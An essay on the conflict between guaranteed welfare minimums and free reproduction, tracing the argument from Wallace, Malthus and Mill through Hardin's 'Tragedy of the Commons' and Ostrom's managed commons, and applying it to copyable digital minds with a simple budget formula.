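# Guaranteed Welfare Minimums and Unrestricted Reproduction: Hardin's Argument and Minds That Can Be Copied

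## The claim and the terms it depends on

Developed countries commonly promise support to every child born in them and let parents have as many children as they like. A long-standing argument in political philosophy and economics holds that no society can keep both practices up for long. Each new person has a claim on public funds, and if anyone may create new people without limit, the claims can grow until no revenue covers them. The best-known modern version is in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin, published when world population was growing at close to its fastest rate on record.

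The prediction has not come true for humans so far, but people now also apply the argument to minds that run on computers, which their owners (or the minds themselves) could copy like any other software. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), whose claims are all tentative, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest that if such minds existed, a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

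### Four propositions

The conflict is easiest to see as a set of four propositions that cannot all hold for long:

1. Everyone who comes to exist is a claimant.
2. Each claimant receives at least a fixed minimum.
3. Anyone may create new claimants at will.
4. Claimants can multiply faster than the resources that support them.

Any three of these can stand together indefinitely. It takes all four to produce a bill that outruns the means of paying it.

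The guaranteed minimum is a level of income or support that a society promises to every member, whatever they or their parents have done. A claimant is any being entitled to it. The clause about parents matters because a society that let children go hungry when their parents had been reckless would not face this problem, since the consequences would stay in the family. The promise may be a basic income, paid regularly to everybody, or only a backstop. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe the usual arrangement in developed countries as a backstop, in which the state steps in for children whose parents fail to provide. A backstop costs far less than paying everyone, but it is just as open-ended.

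Freedom to reproduce means being free to create as many new members as one wishes, whether two or two hundred, without getting permission or first showing that they can be supported.

The word "can" in the proposition about growth is ambiguous. Humans have always been able to bear more children than they do, so if "can" refers to bare capacity, the proposition is true of every human society and doesn't show that any of them will outgrow its resources. A guarantee fails only if claimants actually outgrow resources when people are left free, which requires willingness as well as capacity. Bostrom and colleagues include both conditions in their version, in which support for children would collapse if parents could create arbitrary numbers of them and some parents remained much more willing to do so than others. The number of willing parents needed depends on how fast each can reproduce, which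 differs enormously between humans and software.

### Counting claimants

A census can count human claimants, but digital minds are harder to count. A digital mind runs on computer hardware and may be an emulated human brain or an AI system. The argument concerns digital minds that have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Whether any exist is a separate question. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now and identifies them by outward traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. Shiller chose traits that make a system look like a candidate for moral concern, without settling whether it deserves any. A system with these traits is a claimant only if a society owes it support, or at least believes that it does.

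A copy is a new running instance of a digital mind, which starts in the same state as the original and then diverges from it. The argument about copied minds needs the premise that each copy has its own claim to support. If all the copies of one mind shared a single claim, copying would divide that claim without raising public spending. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether an exact copy is a distinct person or a further instance of the same one. Shiller considers one model on one cluster of processors that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and counts a hundred because users meet that many, though counting by hardware would give one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. Divergence makes it plausible that each copy has its own claim,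 because two instances that have led different lives for a year have separate memories and needs, and paying for one does not keep the other running.

### The budget condition

Suppose a society has N claimants, promises each of them a minimum of m dollars a year, and can raise revenue of R dollars a year for the purpose. It can keep the promise only while

N × m ≤ R.

Now let the number of claimants grow at a steady rate n and revenue at a slower rate g, with m held constant after inflation. The bill after t years is N × m × e^(nt), and revenue is R × e^(gt). The two meet when e^((n − g)t) equals R/(N m). Taking logarithms gives the time at which the guarantee fails:

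T = ln(R/(N m)) / (n − g),

where N, R and m all take their starting values. The ratio R/(N m) measures the cushion, the number of times over that the society could pay the bill at the outset.

In a human example with round numbers, a hypothetical world treasury collects $20 trillion a year and guarantees 8 billion people $1,000 a year each. The guarantee costs $8 trillion a year, so the cushion is 20/8, or 2.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.92. If the number of claimants grows one percentage point a year faster than revenue, T is 0.92 divided by 0.01, or about 92 years.

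The two parts of the formula behave very differently. The cushion enters only through its logarithm, while the gap between the growth rates enters directly. The effect of changing each is as follows:

| Claimants outgrow revenue by | Revenue starts at $20 trillion | Revenue starts at $200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point a year | 92 years | 322 years |
| 10 percentage points a year | 9 years | 32 years |
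| 100 percentage points a year | 11 months | 3.2 years |

Making the society ten times richer at the start adds 230 years in the top row and a little over two in the bottom one. In the bottom row, the number of claimants per dollar of revenue multiplies by about 2.7 every year, a rate no human population could reach. The same arithmetic applies to natural resources. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, find that the time to exhaust the Earth's energy supplies is inversely proportional to the growth rate of demand, and that uncertainty about how much coal, oil, gas or uranium remains does not change their conclusions.

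Great wealth therefore does not solve the problem by itself. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so productive that 5% of its output would give every human $40,000 a year. With the 7.6 billion people of 2018, that takes a world output of about $6 quadrillion, some 50 to 75 times the 2017 level. They consider only humans, and such an economy could easily afford the guarantee for a population of that size. But 5% of output exactly covers the payments, so the cushion is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the guarantee begins to fail as soon as the number of claimants grows faster than revenue. A society that devoted its whole output to the guarantee would have a cushion of 20, which would last about 300 years if claimants grew one percentage point a year faster than revenue, and about three years if they grew a hundred points faster.

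The budget condition as written assumes that revenue doesn't depend on the number of claimants. This holds for beings who only draw support, but most people also pay taxes. If each claimant contributes an average of c dollars a year in tax, the net cost of one more is m − c, and where c exceeds m, every addition makes the guarantee safer. Bostrom and colleagues therefore base their simple version on beings who produce nothing, such as children. They add that productive minds can also cause problems, citing the economist Robin Hanson. Shulman and Bostrom explain that if makers keep producing minds and hardware for as long as the work of one more mind pays for its upkeep, wages fall towards the cost of that upkeep as natural resources run short. The contribution c therefore shrinks as N grows, so a newcomer who would have been a net contributor in a small population may be a net cost in a large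 one.

### A fixed minimum and an equal share

A fixed minimum guarantees each claimant a definite amount, so the scheme can go bankrupt if there are too many claimants. With an equal share, the society sets aside a fund and divides it equally among the claimants, however many there are. More claimants make each share smaller but cannot bankrupt the scheme.

In the example above, an equal share of the $20 trillion starts at $2,500 a head. It falls below $1,000 in year 92, the same year the fixed minimum fails, and reaches $400 in year 183. The treasury stays solvent throughout, but the recipients may not have enough to live on. Subsistence is the lowest income on which a being can keep itself going and replace itself, and an equal share can fall below it even when everyone receives the share they were promised.

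The cost of subsistence also differs between humans and digital minds. For a digital mind, it is roughly the cost of hardware and power, which Shulman and Bostrom expect to fall well below the cost of keeping a human body and brain alive. They argue that if humans and fast-multiplying digital minds shared a stipend equally, each share would fall below what a human can live on while still covering a digital mind's costs.

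Many real guarantees fall between the two forms, because governments raise them as incomes rise. If the minimum grows at a rate h, the denominator of the formula becomes n + h − g, and the guarantee fails sooner. If the law defines the minimum as a set fraction of revenue per claimant, the minimum falls whenever population outgrows revenue, and the guarantee is in effect an equal share. The argument concerns guarantees whose minimum does not fall.

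A population is in the Malthusian condition, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, when it has grown until typical income is close to subsistence. The term describes income relative to need, so a Malthusian society can have advanced technology. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in the discussion notes *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom pictures most humans in this condition as "idle rentiers" who are very poor and scrape by on savings or state subsidies, in a world that has anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality.

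### When the guarantee lasts

The formula for T applies only when n is greater than g. If the two are equal, the cushion stays the same size, and if revenue grows faster, the cushion gets larger every year. A society that can pay the bill today can keep paying it indefinitely without limiting births, provided the number of claimants never grows faster than revenue. Guaranteed welfare and unrestricted reproduction are therefore incompatible only if claimants grow faster than revenue, and the dispute is about whether they do.

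It is false at present for humanity as a whole. The world had 8.25 billion people in October 2025, 0.8% more than a year before, according to the United Nations data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If governments collect a constant share of output, revenue is growing more than two percentage points a year faster than the number of claimants, and at that rate revenue per head doubles in about 30 years. Population growth has also slowed, from a peak of over 2% a year in 1963 to below 1% by 2020, as Ortiz-Ospina shows in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). Even if population grew at the 1963 rate, today's economic growth would keep the guarantee affordable.

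The United Nations (2024) expects population to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. If that projection holds, n will be below zero by the end of the century, and a guarantee for humans could be sustained even if the economy had stopped growing. But the projection depends on a prediction of how many children people will choose to have, and they could choose to have more.

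World averages make guarantees look somewhat more sustainable than they are in some countries. Individual states pay for guarantees, and each has its own n and g. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 1.1% for the euro area in 2026 and a contraction in the Middle East and Central Asia, followed by a strong recovery there in 2027. One bad year only reduces the cushion. A country whose economy grew more slowly than its population for decades would be in the position the formula describes, regardless of growth elsewhere.

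In the very long run, g is also limited. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that any sustained growth in energy use eventually exhausts what the Earth can supply, and then what the Sun can supply. Revenue might grow for a while by using the same energy more efficiently, but if g eventually falls to zero, a fixed guarantee can be maintained only if n falls to zero too.

Physical limits would also slow growth in the number of digital minds, though perhaps late. Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, mentions energy as a possible bottleneck only once producers have made digital minds in large numbers. Such a limit would stop N from growing only after N had become very large, and the guarantee could have failed long before then.

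If the number of claimants would grow faster than revenue, a society can respond in three ways. It can limit reproduction, for instance by legally capping population growth at the growth rate of the economy (n ≤ g). It can withdraw or narrow the guarantee, so that some new members have no claim or a smaller one. Or it can leave reproduction free and let the population grow until most of its members live at subsistence. Bostrom and colleagues see a choice for digital minds between population controls and the risk of mass subsistence, and they prefer the controls. Shulman and Bostrom, writing about a basic income, consider both restricting reproduction and treating humans more favourably than digital minds, and think some combination of the two would be necessary.

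## Hardin's argument and its predecessors

Writers on population set out these choices more than two centuries before anyone applied them to digital minds. They disagreed about how soon a society that fed everyone would run short of food, and about whether law, custom or hunger would have to limit its population.

### Wallace's perfect society

Robert Wallace was a Scottish minister and mathematician who had drafted a pension fund for the widows and orphans of Church of Scotland ministers. His *Various Prospects of Mankind, Nature and Providence* (1761) describes a society without private property, in which everyone works for the public and the public supports everyone. Wallace thought that only such a society could end poverty, but that it would eventually fail because people living so well would multiply until the Earth could not feed them.

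Other utopian writers had not worried about this. Sippel, in *‘Under a perfect government […] the earth would soon be overstocked’* (2014), compares Wallace with James Burgh, whose imaginary settlers in Patagonia double every generation and move on to the empty land around them. Wallace's utopia also spread, from Britain to France and then to other continents, but he asked what would happen once it had filled the planet.

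Its government would then have to limit numbers, and Wallace considered several ways to do this. It could forbid some people to marry, confine women to cloisters, castrate the sons of certain families or abandon a quota of infants to die. Or it could put everyone to death at a set age, higher or lower depending on the harvest. Wallace found all of these inhuman. *Robert Wallace on Population and Utopian Government* summarizes his dilemma: unlimited growth would ruin the society's prosperity, but preventing it would require "cruel and unnatural customs".

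Wallace therefore gave up on the perfect society and argued that God allows vice and injustice because they keep humanity from overstocking the Earth, which would be worse. His list of remedies omits contraception. Every method he lists prevents marriage, mutilates people or kills them, so his conclusion that all limits are cruel doesn't apply to a society with gentler ones.

### Malthus and Godwin

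Wallace placed the crisis in the distant future, after people had cultivated the whole Earth. The political philosopher William Godwin, who proposed his own equal society in 1793, agreed that the crisis was far off and saw no reason to worry about it. Malthus replied that the trouble would start at once.

In the *First Essay on Population* (1798), Malthus reported that the population of the United States, where food was plentiful and people married young, had doubled in 25 years, or about 2.8% a year. He applied this rate to Britain, which he took to have 7 million people, and assumed that food production would grow every 25 years by enough to feed another 7 million. After 25 years there would be 14 million people and food for all of them. After 50 years there would be 28 million people and food for 21 million, and after a century 112 million people and food for 35 million. Godwin's society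 would therefore break down within about 50 years of its founding.

Malthus also wrote that after the breakdown, people would divide up the land again and make each man responsible for supporting his own children, because the community could no longer support every child people chose to have. On this account, parents' duty to pay for their children is a way of controlling population, and a public guarantee removes that duty.

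England already had a limited guarantee under the Poor Laws, which dated from the reign of Elizabeth I. Each parish taxed its property holders to support the destitute. Malthus argued that this made the poor worse off in two ways. It allowed a man to marry with no prospect of supporting a family, and so increased the population without increasing the food supply. It also diverted food to workhouses from labourers outside, who then paid higher prices. He wanted to replace parish relief with county workhouses, which would provide hard fare and be only for cases of extreme distress.

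In the enlarged later editions of *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus complained that the Poor Laws did not deliver what they promised. Nearly starving families in London did not ask the parish for relief because the workhouses were crowded, unhealthy and horrible. This criticism was fair, but it makes the laws weaker evidence for his theory. If hungry families would not take the relief, it is unlikely to have reassured many couples who were deciding whether to marry.

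Malthus wrote in an appendix to *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that he opposed an unfavourable proportion between people and food, which he thought was more common in thinly peopled countries than in populous ones. He denied that he was against a large population as such. His concern was the same ratio that appears in the budget condition, with food in place of revenue.

Godwin eventually answered Malthus with a book, *Of Population* (1820), in which he cited Sparta as a counterexample. Sparta fed its citizens at common tables and pressed them to marry, so by Malthus's reasoning they should have multiplied quickly. Yet Aristotle reports that the number of citizens had fallen to one thousand, though their territory could have maintained 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 infantry.

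Sparta is a weaker counterexample than Godwin supposed. Each citizen had to contribute to the common table, and Aristotle notes that those who became too poor to contribute lost their citizenship. The Spartan guarantee therefore failed the people who needed it, and part of the decline in citizens may have come from men losing their citizenship rather than from fewer births. Godwin also attributed most of America's growth to immigration, when most of it came from births. Still, Malthus had shown how fast a population can grow when nothing restrains it, and Godwin was right to ask for evidence that a population with a secure food supply actually grows that fast.

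### Lloyd's common pasture

William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, explained why sensible people might overpopulate a country even when they can see the harm. In *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833), Lloyd compares a private field with a common. A farmer whose own field is fully stocked gains nothing by adding cattle, because the new animals eat grass that the rest of the herd would have eaten. On a common, the new animals mostly eat grass that other people's cattle would have eaten, so farmers go on adding animals long after they would have stopped on their own land.

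Lloyd made the same point about work. If two people work together and share the product equally, each gets only half the benefit of any extra effort and bears only half the loss from any slacking. With three partners the motive to work falls to a third, and in a large group it practically disappears. The same applies to children raised at public expense, because the whole society shares the cost of maintaining them and the couple who decide to marry hardly feel it.

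Lloyd thought that overpopulation does not prove that a country's people are reckless, since its institutions may be at fault. He also thought that the costs of having children could spread to other families even without poor relief. The labour market is itself a kind of common, open to everyone who is born, so a couple's children compete with everyone else's for work and lower the general wage.

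### Mill's two rights

John Stuart Mill put the incompatibility in terms of rights in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), distinguishing people who already exist from those who might. He argued that no one is responsible for having been born, so the rich should make any financial sacrifice needed to ensure that everyone now alive has enough. But he did not extend this duty to all their descendants. If society promised to feed them too, population would grow at a constant rate while output grew more and more slowly, until taxes for poor relief took the whole national income and no one could afford to pay them.

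Mill grants that everyone has a right to live but denies that anyone has a right "to bring creatures into life, to be supported by other people". He argues that a state could guarantee well-paid work to everyone born, provided that no one was born without its consent. He thinks this would require restrictions on marriage or severe penalties for having children one could not support. Alternatively, society could leave the poor free to have children and refuse to feed them, but it could not "take the feeding upon itself, and leave the multiplying free".

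Mill illustrated the mechanism with numbers in his account of the allowance system, under which many English parishes topped up low wages out of local taxes before 1834. Suppose that labourers earn seven shillings a week and will go on having children as long as they have at least that much to live on. The parish adds three shillings, raising their income to ten. They have more children, the extra workers compete for jobs, and the wage falls to four shillings. Wage and allowance together now come to seven, so the labourers are no better off and the taxpayers are supporting more of them. Mill believed that this had happened, and that families had ended up even poorer than before. The result depends on labourers responding to a higher income by having more children. If they got used to ten shillings and had fewer children to keep it, the allowance would have achieved its purpose.

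Mill then reports a finding that is hard to reconcile with his own dilemma. In his view, evidence that the Poor Law commissioners had collected from parishes across England proved that a right to relief could be safe, and he called it "irrevocably established" that society could insure every member against extreme want. Relief could be ample in necessities if it came with conditions people disliked, such as less freedom and fewer small pleasures. On this evidence, a society can feed everyone without licensing births if it makes support unpleasant enough that few people plan to rely on it.

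Mill also doubted that restraint would need much legal enforcement. A labourer knows that his own children will not noticeably lower the general wage, just as a soldier knows that the army will not lose the battle because one man runs away. The disgrace of running keeps the soldier in the ranks, and Mill expected large families to become disgraceful too once labourers believed that overcrowding kept them poor. If most people complied, the law could fairly compel the rest. Mill thought even that would be unnecessary if women had equal rights, since it was seldom the wife who chose to have too many children.

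### "The Tragedy of the Commons"

Hardin delivered the essay as a presidential address to a meeting of scientists in Utah in June 1968, and *Science* published it that December. Fischel points out that Hardin's primary target was population growth, though readers now know the essay mainly as one about pastures, fisheries and pollution. Economists had already analysed those cases, among them H. Scott Gordon, who wrote on fisheries in 1954.

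Hardin starts from the premise that a finite world can support only a finite population, so population growth must eventually be zero. He rules out emigration to space and warns against expecting new technology to solve the problem. He then asks at what size the population should stop growing. A person needs about 1,600 kilocalories a day merely to stay alive, and anything beyond that, from work to music, takes more energy. The largest possible population would have no energy to spare for these activities, so the best population must be smaller. Hardin doubts that people left to themselves would stop at the best size, because when he wrote, no prosperous population had been at zero growth for long. That is no longer true, as Japan's population, for instance, has been shrinking since about 2010.

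He then takes up Lloyd's pasture, where each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. Hardin puts the benefit at nearly +1, which goes entirely to the owner, and the damage from overgrazing at −1, which all the herdsmen share. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and together they destroy the pasture.

Taken literally, these numbers do not produce a tragedy, because a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 leave the group no worse off. The argument works if the damage is larger than the gain. Suppose k herdsmen share the total damage D equally. The owner bears D/k, so he adds the animal whenever D is less than k, while the group loses whenever D is more than 1. With a hundred herdsmen, an owner would add an animal worth 1 even if it did damage worth 50.

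Hardin says that a common can work well for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep down the numbers of people and animals. It fails once peace and good order let those numbers grow. Wallace had argued, in much the same way, that vice keeps population down.

With pollution, people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner's share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it up. Private property can protect a pasture, but nobody can easily fence the air, so Hardin recommends laws and taxes that make polluting more expensive. He adds that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system at the time. A frontiersman who killed a bison for its tongue and left the rest did little harm when there were millions of bison, but the same act would do great harm with only a few thousand left. Hardin's point also applies to large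 families, which might do no harm until a continent becomes crowded.

Hardin concedes that if each family depended only on its own resources, and the children of improvident parents starved, there would be "no public interest in controlling the breeding of families". People who had too many children would leave fewer surviving descendants, as happens among birds that lay more eggs than they can feed. But modern societies do not let children starve. Hardin concludes that in a welfare state, combining the freedom to breed with an equal right to the commons for everyone born must lead to tragedy. He asks what such a state could do about a family, religion, race or class that decided to outbreed the others to become more powerful.

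With this concession, Hardin's case for controlling births depends on parents not bearing the full cost of their children. He does not object to large families as such. Collins (2011), in *Population and the tragedy of the commons*, pairs the passage with a remark by the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that as long as parents are financially responsible for their children, any harm that population growth does to living standards stays within the family. Hardin and Caplan both accept this conditional claim but disagree about whether parents do pay.

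Collins doubts the conditional itself, because families burden one another in ways that have nothing to do with welfare. His examples include resources that nobody charges for, scarce land such as beachfront, and the breakdown of order in Rwanda in 1994, after family plots had become too small to live on. Hardin's own section on pollution supports the objection. A couple who pay every bill for ten children still add ten people's waste to the air and water. The concession therefore holds only if public support is the only burden that families place on others, and Hardin himself counts pollution as another.

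Hardin then attacks the United Nations. In late 1967 some thirty countries had endorsed a statement that decisions about family size must rest irrevocably with the family. The statement based this on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which describes the family as the natural unit of society, and Hardin replied that anyone who loved the truth must deny the Declaration's validity. His argument did not require rejecting the whole Declaration, which does not mention family size. Article 16 includes a right to found a family, and Article 25 promises everyone an adequate standard of living. By Hardin's reasoning, these rights conflict only if founding a family means having any number of children at public expense, a reading Mill had already rejected.

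Hardin thinks that simply asking people to have fewer children would defeat itself. Those who ignored the appeal would have more children than those who responded, and if the children grew up to resemble their parents, each generation would contain fewer people who responded. He also objects on psychological grounds that people who hear an appeal to conscience get the message that society will condemn them if they refuse and secretly think them fools if they agree.

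His remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected. His examples are milder than the phrase suggests. Society forbids bank robbery outright, but it uses meters and fines to limit parking, and drivers can still park all day if they pay. Taxes are compulsory because voluntary ones would favour people without a conscience. Hardin admits that such arrangements can be unjust, as he thinks inherited wealth is (partly for eugenic reasons), but he holds that injustice is better than ruin. He closes with a history of societies giving up one common after another, first in gathering food and later in disposing of waste, and places births at the end of it. As Collins notes, the essay contains no plan for restricting births. A tax on large families, a quota and a licence would all fit Hardin's formula.

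### The cost-sharing argument

The essay contains two arguments against free reproduction, and Hardin moves between them without marking the change. One concerns who pays for children. It descends from Lloyd and runs as follows:

1. The public pays part of the cost of each child, and parents do not lose this support by having more children.
2. Parents decide whether to have another child by comparing what the child is worth to them with what they will pay.
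3. Some possible children are worth more to their parents than the parents would pay, but worth less to everyone together than they would cost in total.
4. No law or custom prevents parents from having these children.
5. Therefore parents have some children whose total cost exceeds their total benefit.

In a simple example, a child costs $100 to raise. The parents value having the child at $30 and pay $20 of the cost. A million taxpayers, including the parents, split the remaining $80. Counted as one taxpayer, the couple owes less than a hundredth of a cent of that, so they gain about $10 by having the child. Society as a whole, including the parents, spends $100 for a benefit worth $30 and loses $70.

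One such child is no burden to anybody. But if all million taxpayers are couples in the same position and all of them have the child, each couple still gains 10 from its own decision but pays 80 towards the others' children. Each ends up 70 worse off than if nobody had had a child. Once more than 125,000 couples (one in eight) have a child, even those couples are worse off than if nobody had. A couple can't avoid the loss by not having a child, because its taxes would stay almost exactly the same.

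In this example, a birth is harmful if the parents value the child at more than 20 and less than 100. If parents paid the whole cost, that range would disappear, and the public would no longer have an interest in family size. This is Hardin's concession, put in numbers. A charge of a little over 10 would also change these parents' minds, so the argument supports a charge rather than a ban. But a charge is hard to collect from parents who have no money, and if the state takes it out of what the child would have lived on, the minimum is no longer guaranteed.

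The loss of 70 also depends on counting only what the child is worth to the parents. A child who later pays taxes, looks after the old or invents something benefits others too, and if those benefits came to more than 70, the birth would be a gain for society. The child's life may also be worth a great deal to the child. Population ethicists disagree about whether a possible person's future happiness is a reason to create that person, and Hardin does not discuss the question.

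Hardin concludes that guaranteed welfare will lead to too many children, but this does not establish that the guarantee will fail. The excess may be small, such as 2.3 children per couple where 2.1 would be best. The guarantee fails only if parents also want so many subsidised children that the number of claimants grows faster than revenue. Hardin assumes they will, as Malthus and Mill did, but he gives no figures for how much of the cost of raising a child the public bears, and cites no study of whether welfare payments lead people to have more children. He also assumes that a welfare state resembles an open pasture, though a state can set conditions on its support, as the Poor Law commissioners had recommended.

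### The selection argument

The other argument is about who has the children. It would apply even if the average couple wanted very few:

1. People differ in how many children they have when they are free to choose.
2. Children tend to take after their parents in this respect, through genes or upbringing.
3. The children of large families survive and have children of their own at about the same rate as other people.
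4. These conditions last for many generations.
5. Therefore people disposed to have large families become an ever larger share of the population, and the average birth rate rises towards theirs.

Suppose that 99% of a population have two surviving children per couple, which keeps their numbers steady, and that 1% have four. If all children go on to have as many children as their parents did and marry within their own group, the small group doubles each generation. The total population barely grows for the first few generations, but after seven, or about two centuries, the small group makes up over half of it. After ten generations, the small group makes up 91% of the population, which is by then eleven times its original size.

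Hardin's argument depends heavily on the premise that children inherit their parents' tendency to have large families. If only half the children of large families go on to have large families and the other half have two children each, the group doubles each generation but loses half its members to the majority, so it doesn't grow and its share of the population never rises. Hardin recognises that he needs this premise and says that cultural transmission would serve as well as genetic. That is right in principle, but cultural inheritance is much less reliable, because people can leave the religion or way of life they grew up in. Hardin offers no measurement of how closely children resemble their parents in family size, and names no group that had followed the policy of outbreeding he warns about.

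Public support matters to this argument only because it helps the children of large families survive. If those children starved, as in Hardin's concession, selection would work against large families. A welfare state prevents starvation, but so does ordinary prosperity. A wealthy sect whose members paid for all their own children would multiply just as fast without a welfare guarantee.

### Which conclusions need which premises

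Hardin's conclusions do not all have the same support. Some follow from one of the two arguments and get no help from the other.

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Population growth must stop eventually | A finite world |
| Parents now have too many children | The cost-sharing premises |
| Without public support there would be no public interest in family size | The cost-sharing premises, and no other shared costs |
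| Appeals to conscience will fail in the long run | The selection premises |
| Low birth rates will not last | The selection premises |
| The guarantee will run out of money | Either argument, if claimants then outgrow revenue |

The finiteness of the world supports less of Hardin's argument than his opening suggests. Population growth has to end in a finite world, but people might end it by choosing small families. To rule that out, Hardin has to show either that public support will keep birth rates too high or that selection will raise them again later.

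The case for coercion also depends on whether the problem is cost-sharing or selection. If it is cost-sharing, a charge, a less attractive form of relief or Mill's public disapproval might each give parents a reason to consider what their children cost others. The state could also stop paying, as Hardin recommended for foreign aid in "Lifeboat Ethics" (1974). If the problem is selection, disapproval works only on people who care about it, and their share of the population shrinks. A charge has a similar weakness, because those who want children most will pay it. Only a limit that binds everyone would work, and it would have to stay in force for as long as the differences between people remained heritable.

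Mill expected that once respect for small families was established, each generation would pass it on to the next, and the few who ignored it would remain few. Hardin expected the descendants of those few to replace the rest of the population. Evidence could settle this disagreement, since the outcome depends on whether children follow their own parents or the society around them.

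## Is a welfare state a commons?

Hardin treated public support for children as a commons, like a pasture open to everybody. The comparison works only if people gain access to a welfare state and share its resources as they do with his pasture, and if each additional child leaves others worse off, as each additional cow does. Historians and anthropologists have disputed his account of pastures, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether additional children leave others worse off.

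### Commons with members and rules

Hardin asked his readers to picture "a pasture open to all", but access to medieval English commons was restricted. According to *No Tragedy on the Commons* (Buck 1985, published under the name Susan Cox), only people who had inherited or been granted the right to graze a common could use it. Many villages also fixed the number of animals each person could graze, a practice called stinting. The system worked for several hundred years, and Buck considers it a success in its time. She attributes its decline to widespread abuse of the rules, which Hardin would have expected, and to land reform and the industrial revolution.

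Feeny, Berkes, McCay and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later*, think Hardin confused a type of resource with a set of rules for using it. It is hard to keep people out of fisheries, forests and pastures, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Such a resource may be open to anyone, or it may belong to a private owner, the state, or a community that excludes outsiders and regulates its own members. Feeny and colleagues agree with Hardin about open access, which led to the near-extinction of the bison and the collapse of many whale stocks, but they disagree that joint ownership by a community has the same result.

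Their cases suggest that the power to exclude people matters more than the type of owner. Around James Bay in Canada, indigenous communities managed hunting and fishing grounds jointly. At least twice, the system collapsed when outsiders moved in and recovered when the communities could exclude them again. In Nepal, the government nationalised the forests in 1957 to save them. Villagers lost control of the woods near their homes and cut them down faster, because state property that nobody guards is open to everyone in practice. These cases refute the claim that ruin is inevitable, but they can't show how often commons succeed, since researchers tend to study the ones that lasted.

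### Villages that rationed by household

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. Those that lasted include the forests and meadows that Japanese villages held jointly. Feeny and colleagues describe the villages' rules. Village leaders set when people could start and stop harvesting, and restricted the tools they could use. In some villages everyone cut thatch together and then distributed the bundles to households at random. This let the village control the total harvest, and because any household might receive any bundle, everyone had a reason to work with some care. Guards patrolled the land, and written rules set a rising scale of fines.

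Ostrom also reports that the right to use the commons belonged to the household, not to each person in it, and that a household could not split in two without the village's permission. Every household had access, but a couple with eight children had the same right as a couple with two, so parents could not use the commons to make the village help support another child. Ostrom notes that population grew by only about 0.025% a year between 1721 and 1846. The household rule can explain only part of this slow growth, because famine, late marriage and infanticide also kept numbers down.

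From her comparison, Ostrom drew eight features that lasting commons tend to share. Several of them matter for a welfare state:

- It is clear who has a right to use the resource.
- The rules limit what each person takes and fit local conditions.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- Monitors who answer to the users watch for cheating.
- Penalties start small and rise with the offence.

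Feeny and colleagues describe how fishermen at Alanya in Turkey, alarmed by growing numbers and frequent conflicts, took only 15 years to work out such rules. They spaced the fishing sites so that boats did not interfere with each other, drew lots for starting positions and then took turns at the best sites.

### Hardin's amendment and the open door

Hardin accepted much of this criticism. *Uncommon Tragedy*, an article from the socialist press, reports that he wrote to *New Scientist* in October 1988 that his title should have been "The tragedy of the unmanaged commons". In a later encyclopedia article, he acknowledged that stinting had protected some English pastures. He called these managed commons and thought their success depended on how well they were managed.

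The same article applies the idea to a public guarantee. The United States government insured deposits at savings and loan associations. Since taxpayers would cover any losses, these lenders had a reason to take excessive risks and depositors had no reason to stop them. Federal supervision was weak, many lenders failed, and taxpayers bore the cost. This is a better model for a welfare state than a pasture is, because the overused resource was a promise to pay.

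Hardin also doubted that sharing by need could work on a large scale. He cited the Hutterites, a religious group whose colonies hold goods in common. In his account, shame keeps members working and limits what they ask for, but as a colony approaches 150 people, they start to contribute less and demand more. A welfare state has millions of members, but it relies on tax offices, eligibility rules and courts more than on shame.

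Every existing welfare state is therefore a managed commons, and ruin no longer follows simply from the fact that people share. But Ostrom's examples don't show that unlimited entry is harmless either. The villages that succeeded limited both the number of users and what each could take. They show that people can manage a shared resource, and a welfare state manages some things more tightly than others:

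| | Japanese village commons | Typical welfare state |
|---|---|---|
| Entry from outside | The village excludes outsiders | Immigration and residence rules |
| Entry from within | New households need permission | Children of members join at birth |
| Effect of a larger family | No increase in the household's right | More schooling, health care and often cash |
| Limits on use | Harvest dates and restrictions on tools | Amounts and conditions set by law |
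| Enforcement | Guards and rising fines | Audits, repayment and penalties |

A welfare state can turn away migrants, check claims for sickness benefit and prosecute tax cheats, but the number of children born into it depends on their parents. Hardin's description still fits in this one respect. A village that let each household add new users at will, each with a full share, would have lacked Ostrom's first rule, which is to set clear boundaries on who may use the resource.

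Open entry ruins a pasture because cows eat grass without producing any. A welfare state, by contrast, gets its revenue from its own members, and today's children will provide most of it in forty years. The danger of open entry therefore depends on whether new members cost the others more than they contribute.

### What parents already pay

Parents provide much of the money and care their child needs, whereas Hardin's herdsman bears only a small part of the damage that an extra cow does to the pasture. *Taxing reproduction* (Vanhuysse, Medgyesi and Gál, 2023) measured what people of working age gave to others in 12 European countries around 2010. It counted taxes net of benefits, spending on family members, and the market value of unpaid care and housework. Parents contributed only 73% as much as non-parents in net taxes, but 2.66 times as much when family spending and unpaid work were included.

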